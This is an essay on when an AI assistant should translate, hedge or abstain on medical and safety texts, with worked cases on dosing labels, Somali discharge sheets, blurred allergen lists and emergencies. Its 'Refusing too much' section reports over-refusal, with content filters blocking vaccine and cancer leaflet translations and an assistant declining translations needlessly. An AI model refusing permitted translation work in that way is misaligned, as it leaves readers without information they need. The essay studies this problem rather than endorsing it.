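Tests of translation mostly score finished text, so they don't measure whether a system declines at the right times. Some scoring rules favour guessing. In the test on Indian prescriptions, a blank in a hard-to-read field counted as a miss. Under a rule like that, a model that guesses and is right 60% of the time gains an average of 0.6 points per guess. If each wrong guess lost 9 points, the same model would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 points per guess. An assistant trained for the first score may do badly on the second.

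User feedback can have the same effect. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to reduce unnecessary caveats, partly in response to users' complaints. Fewer needless caveats help someone translating a label, but the same training could also remove the occasional caveat that the reader needs.

### Refusing too much

Content filters can block a translation for no good reason. In the 2026 four-model study, Anyaegbuna and colleagues requested 704 translations of vaccine sheets and cancer leaflets, and filters blocked two of them. Words for body parts or diseases probably triggered the filters. Both failures involved Kimi K2, out of its 176 translations (1.1%), while the other three models completed all 528 of theirs.

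With B = 1, a 1.1% chance of getting nothing gives the average reader an expected loss of about 0.01, compared with 0.63 from harmful errors at the Spanish error rate. But the average hides how unevenly blocking may fall, since a filter that reacts to particular words may block the same leaflet for everyone who needs it. Anyaegbuna and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for subjects such as reproductive cancers and sexually transmitted infections. An assistant that abstains can also suggest an alternative, which a filter doesn't do.

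In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI told its models to translate sensitive text that a user supplies, with a few exceptions, even if the models wouldn't have written it. The company reasoned that the user already has the text and could translate it with many other tools. This matters for hazard labels because the label on a cleaning product may name the chemicals that produce a toxic gas when mixed with the product, and the reader needs to know exactly which ones they are.

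An assistant can be too cautious even without a filter. If it declined every Spanish translation because 7% contain a clinically significant error, it would lose 0.30 in value each time in the illustrative model, and more if the reader had no other source of help.

### Leaving out part of a text

Declining to translate one line while translating the rest can confuse people. A reader may assume that the missing line was unimportant, or fill the gap using the line above. Worse, the remaining lines may be unsafe on their own. If a painkiller label reads "Take 1 tablet when you have pain. No more than 3 tablets a day," and the assistant withholds only the second sentence, the reader sees no limit on how many tablets they can take in a day.

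The assistant should therefore withhold everything the reader would need to act safely. For a medicine, that means withholding the amount, timing, maximum and conditions together. It can still translate the medicine's name and storage instructions, because neither includes the dose.

The assistant should make any gap in the translation obvious. It can keep the line's number, copy the original words if they are legible, and write "I can't translate this dose reliably. Don't take the medicine until a pharmacist has explained this line." Telling the user to wait is right only if waiting is safe. Missing a dose may be dangerous for someone who takes insulin or an epilepsy medicine, so the assistant should tell them to call a pharmacist or doctor immediately.

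If an assistant would have to leave most lines of a document untranslated, a short message about what kind of document it is and whom to contact would be clearer than a partial translation.

### A procedure

These steps are an inference from the evidence and the model above, and no one has tested them as a whole.

1. If someone may be in immediate danger, give the emergency number and the most urgent instruction first.
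2. Find the lines that the reader will act on, such as doses, allergens and hazards. Take account of anything the reader has mentioned about age, weight or allergies.
3. Check that those lines are complete and legible. If a photo could supply something missing, ask for one, and translate whatever doesn't depend on it in the meantime.
4. Translate the important lines, check them in the background, and look for wording with more than one meaning.
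5. Translate plainly if there is no specific doubt and the language pair has a good record. Hedge if the assistant can name the doubtful words and the reader has a way to settle them.
6. Abstain if the doubt covers the whole instruction and the reader can reach someone better placed in time. If nobody is within reach, compare the translation with what the reader would otherwise do.

Most of these choices call for judgement, but a few fixed rules would help. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to rules, except where mistakes would be so severe that predictability becomes critical. Two situations seem to meet that test. The assistant should never guess an illegible digit in a dose or call a food free of an allergen based on an incomplete ingredient list.

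### An English dosing label for a Spanish reader

A parent who reads Spanish takes a sharp photo of the English label on a child's fever syrup. The label reads "Give 5 ml every 4 hours if needed, but no more than 5 doses in 24 hours."

The assistant should translate the dosing instruction plainly. English to Spanish has the best record of any language pair in the hospital studies, and the wording has only one reasonable meaning. The assistant should keep "5 ml" exactly as printed and put the maximum next to the dose. A general notice that translations can contain errors would only weaken the instruction.

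The stakes are still high enough to justify checks that require nothing from the reader. If a wrong dose for a child is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, the highest acceptable error rate is 1%, and the available studies can't show that any system stays below it. The assistant could translate the label a second time in the background and compare the numbers, which would catch some errors. If the doses differ, it should reread the label. If it still can't tell which dose is right, it should say it is unsure or decline to give one.

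If the label has a table of doses by weight and the parent hasn't mentioned the child's weight, the assistant can translate the whole table, but it shouldn't choose a row.

### Somali discharge instructions

If a nurse asks for a Somali translation of English discharge instructions, the assistant can draft one, but it should mark the draft as not ready for the patient and refer the nurse to the hospital's translator, as American rules require for text like this. An interpreter can explain the essentials by phone before the family leaves.

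The decision is harder if a relative photographs the English sheet at home that evening. No published evidence shows that a current LLM can safely translate doses into Somali. The hospital can provide an interpreter by phone, so declining does less harm than it would where no interpreter is available. The assistant should not translate the dosing instructions. It should copy the names of the medicines and give the hospital's phone number, with an English sentence the relative can use to ask for a Somali interpreter.

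If the assistant doesn't translate the symptoms that should send a patient back to hospital, the family may stay at home with a dangerous symptom, which is much the same harm that a bad translation could cause. If a correct translation is worth 1, declining is worth −3 and a harmful error is worth −4, translating is better than declining as long as the chance of a harmful error is below (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 4) = 80%. A current model might well meet that limit, so the assistant should translate these lines in short sentences, mark them as uncertain, and add that the family should call if anything seems wrong.

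The relative reads only Somali, so the warning has to be in Somali too, and the model that may have mistranslated the instructions could also mistranslate the warning. Developers could solve this with a few prepared phrases, such as "This translation may be wrong. Call the hospital before taking the medicine."

### A blurred ingredient list for an allergic child

A parent abroad sends a photo of a biscuit packet and asks whether the biscuits are safe for a child with a peanut allergy. The second half of the ingredient list is too blurred to read.

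If the legible half of the label lists peanuts, the assistant can immediately answer that the child shouldn't eat the biscuits, because nothing in the other half could change that. If it doesn't, the assistant should ask for a close-up of the rest. That reply should open with "I can't tell yet whether this is safe" rather than "There are no peanuts in the part I can read", because a hurried parent may stop reading after the first sentence.

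A correct answer has little benefit here, since the child can eat something else, but a mistake could be fatal. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the assistant should answer only when the chance of a mistake is below about 0.1%. If the packet is torn or the parent can't take a better photo, the assistant should advise against giving the child the biscuits. It has no reason to guess the missing words.

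If the new photo shows the full ingredient list and peanuts aren't on it, the assistant should say so without calling the biscuits "peanut-free", and it should translate any notice about traces.

### An emergency with no interpreter

A patient who reads only Tigrinya arrives at a small hospital at night with chest pain. The interpreting service has nobody available for 20 minutes, and the staff can't wait that long to start.

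Here the assistant should translate despite its weak record in Tigrinya, one short sentence at a time, while someone keeps trying to reach an interpreter. The nurse should choose requests whose mistranslation would be obvious. If "Point to where it hurts" is mistranslated, the patient will probably look puzzled or do something unexpected, and the nurse can try again. A higher error rate is acceptable in a conversation than on a label, because someone reading a label has no such chance to discover and correct a mistake.

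"Are you allergic to penicillin?" is riskier, because a patient who nods may have misunderstood the question. The nurse can ask to see any medicines or medical papers the patient is carrying, and should treat the patient's allergy status as unknown until an interpreter confirms it. Anything that can wait 20 minutes, such as a detailed explanation of a procedure, should wait.

Sometimes no professional is present. Suppose a toddler has drunk drain cleaner and the parent can't read the Thai label. The assistant should give the local emergency number first, then translate the first-aid text in a few short lines.

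In the 2025 Model Spec's example of a gas leak in a kitchen, OpenAI approved of suggesting that the user leave and call for help, and rejected a detailed list of steps. That example concerns the model's own advice, but the instructions on the bottle come from the manufacturer, so the assistant should translate them, taking particular care with any "do not". It can also write a message in Thai for a neighbour: "My child drank this. Please call an ambulance." The parent should take the bottle to the hospital so that staff can read the label.
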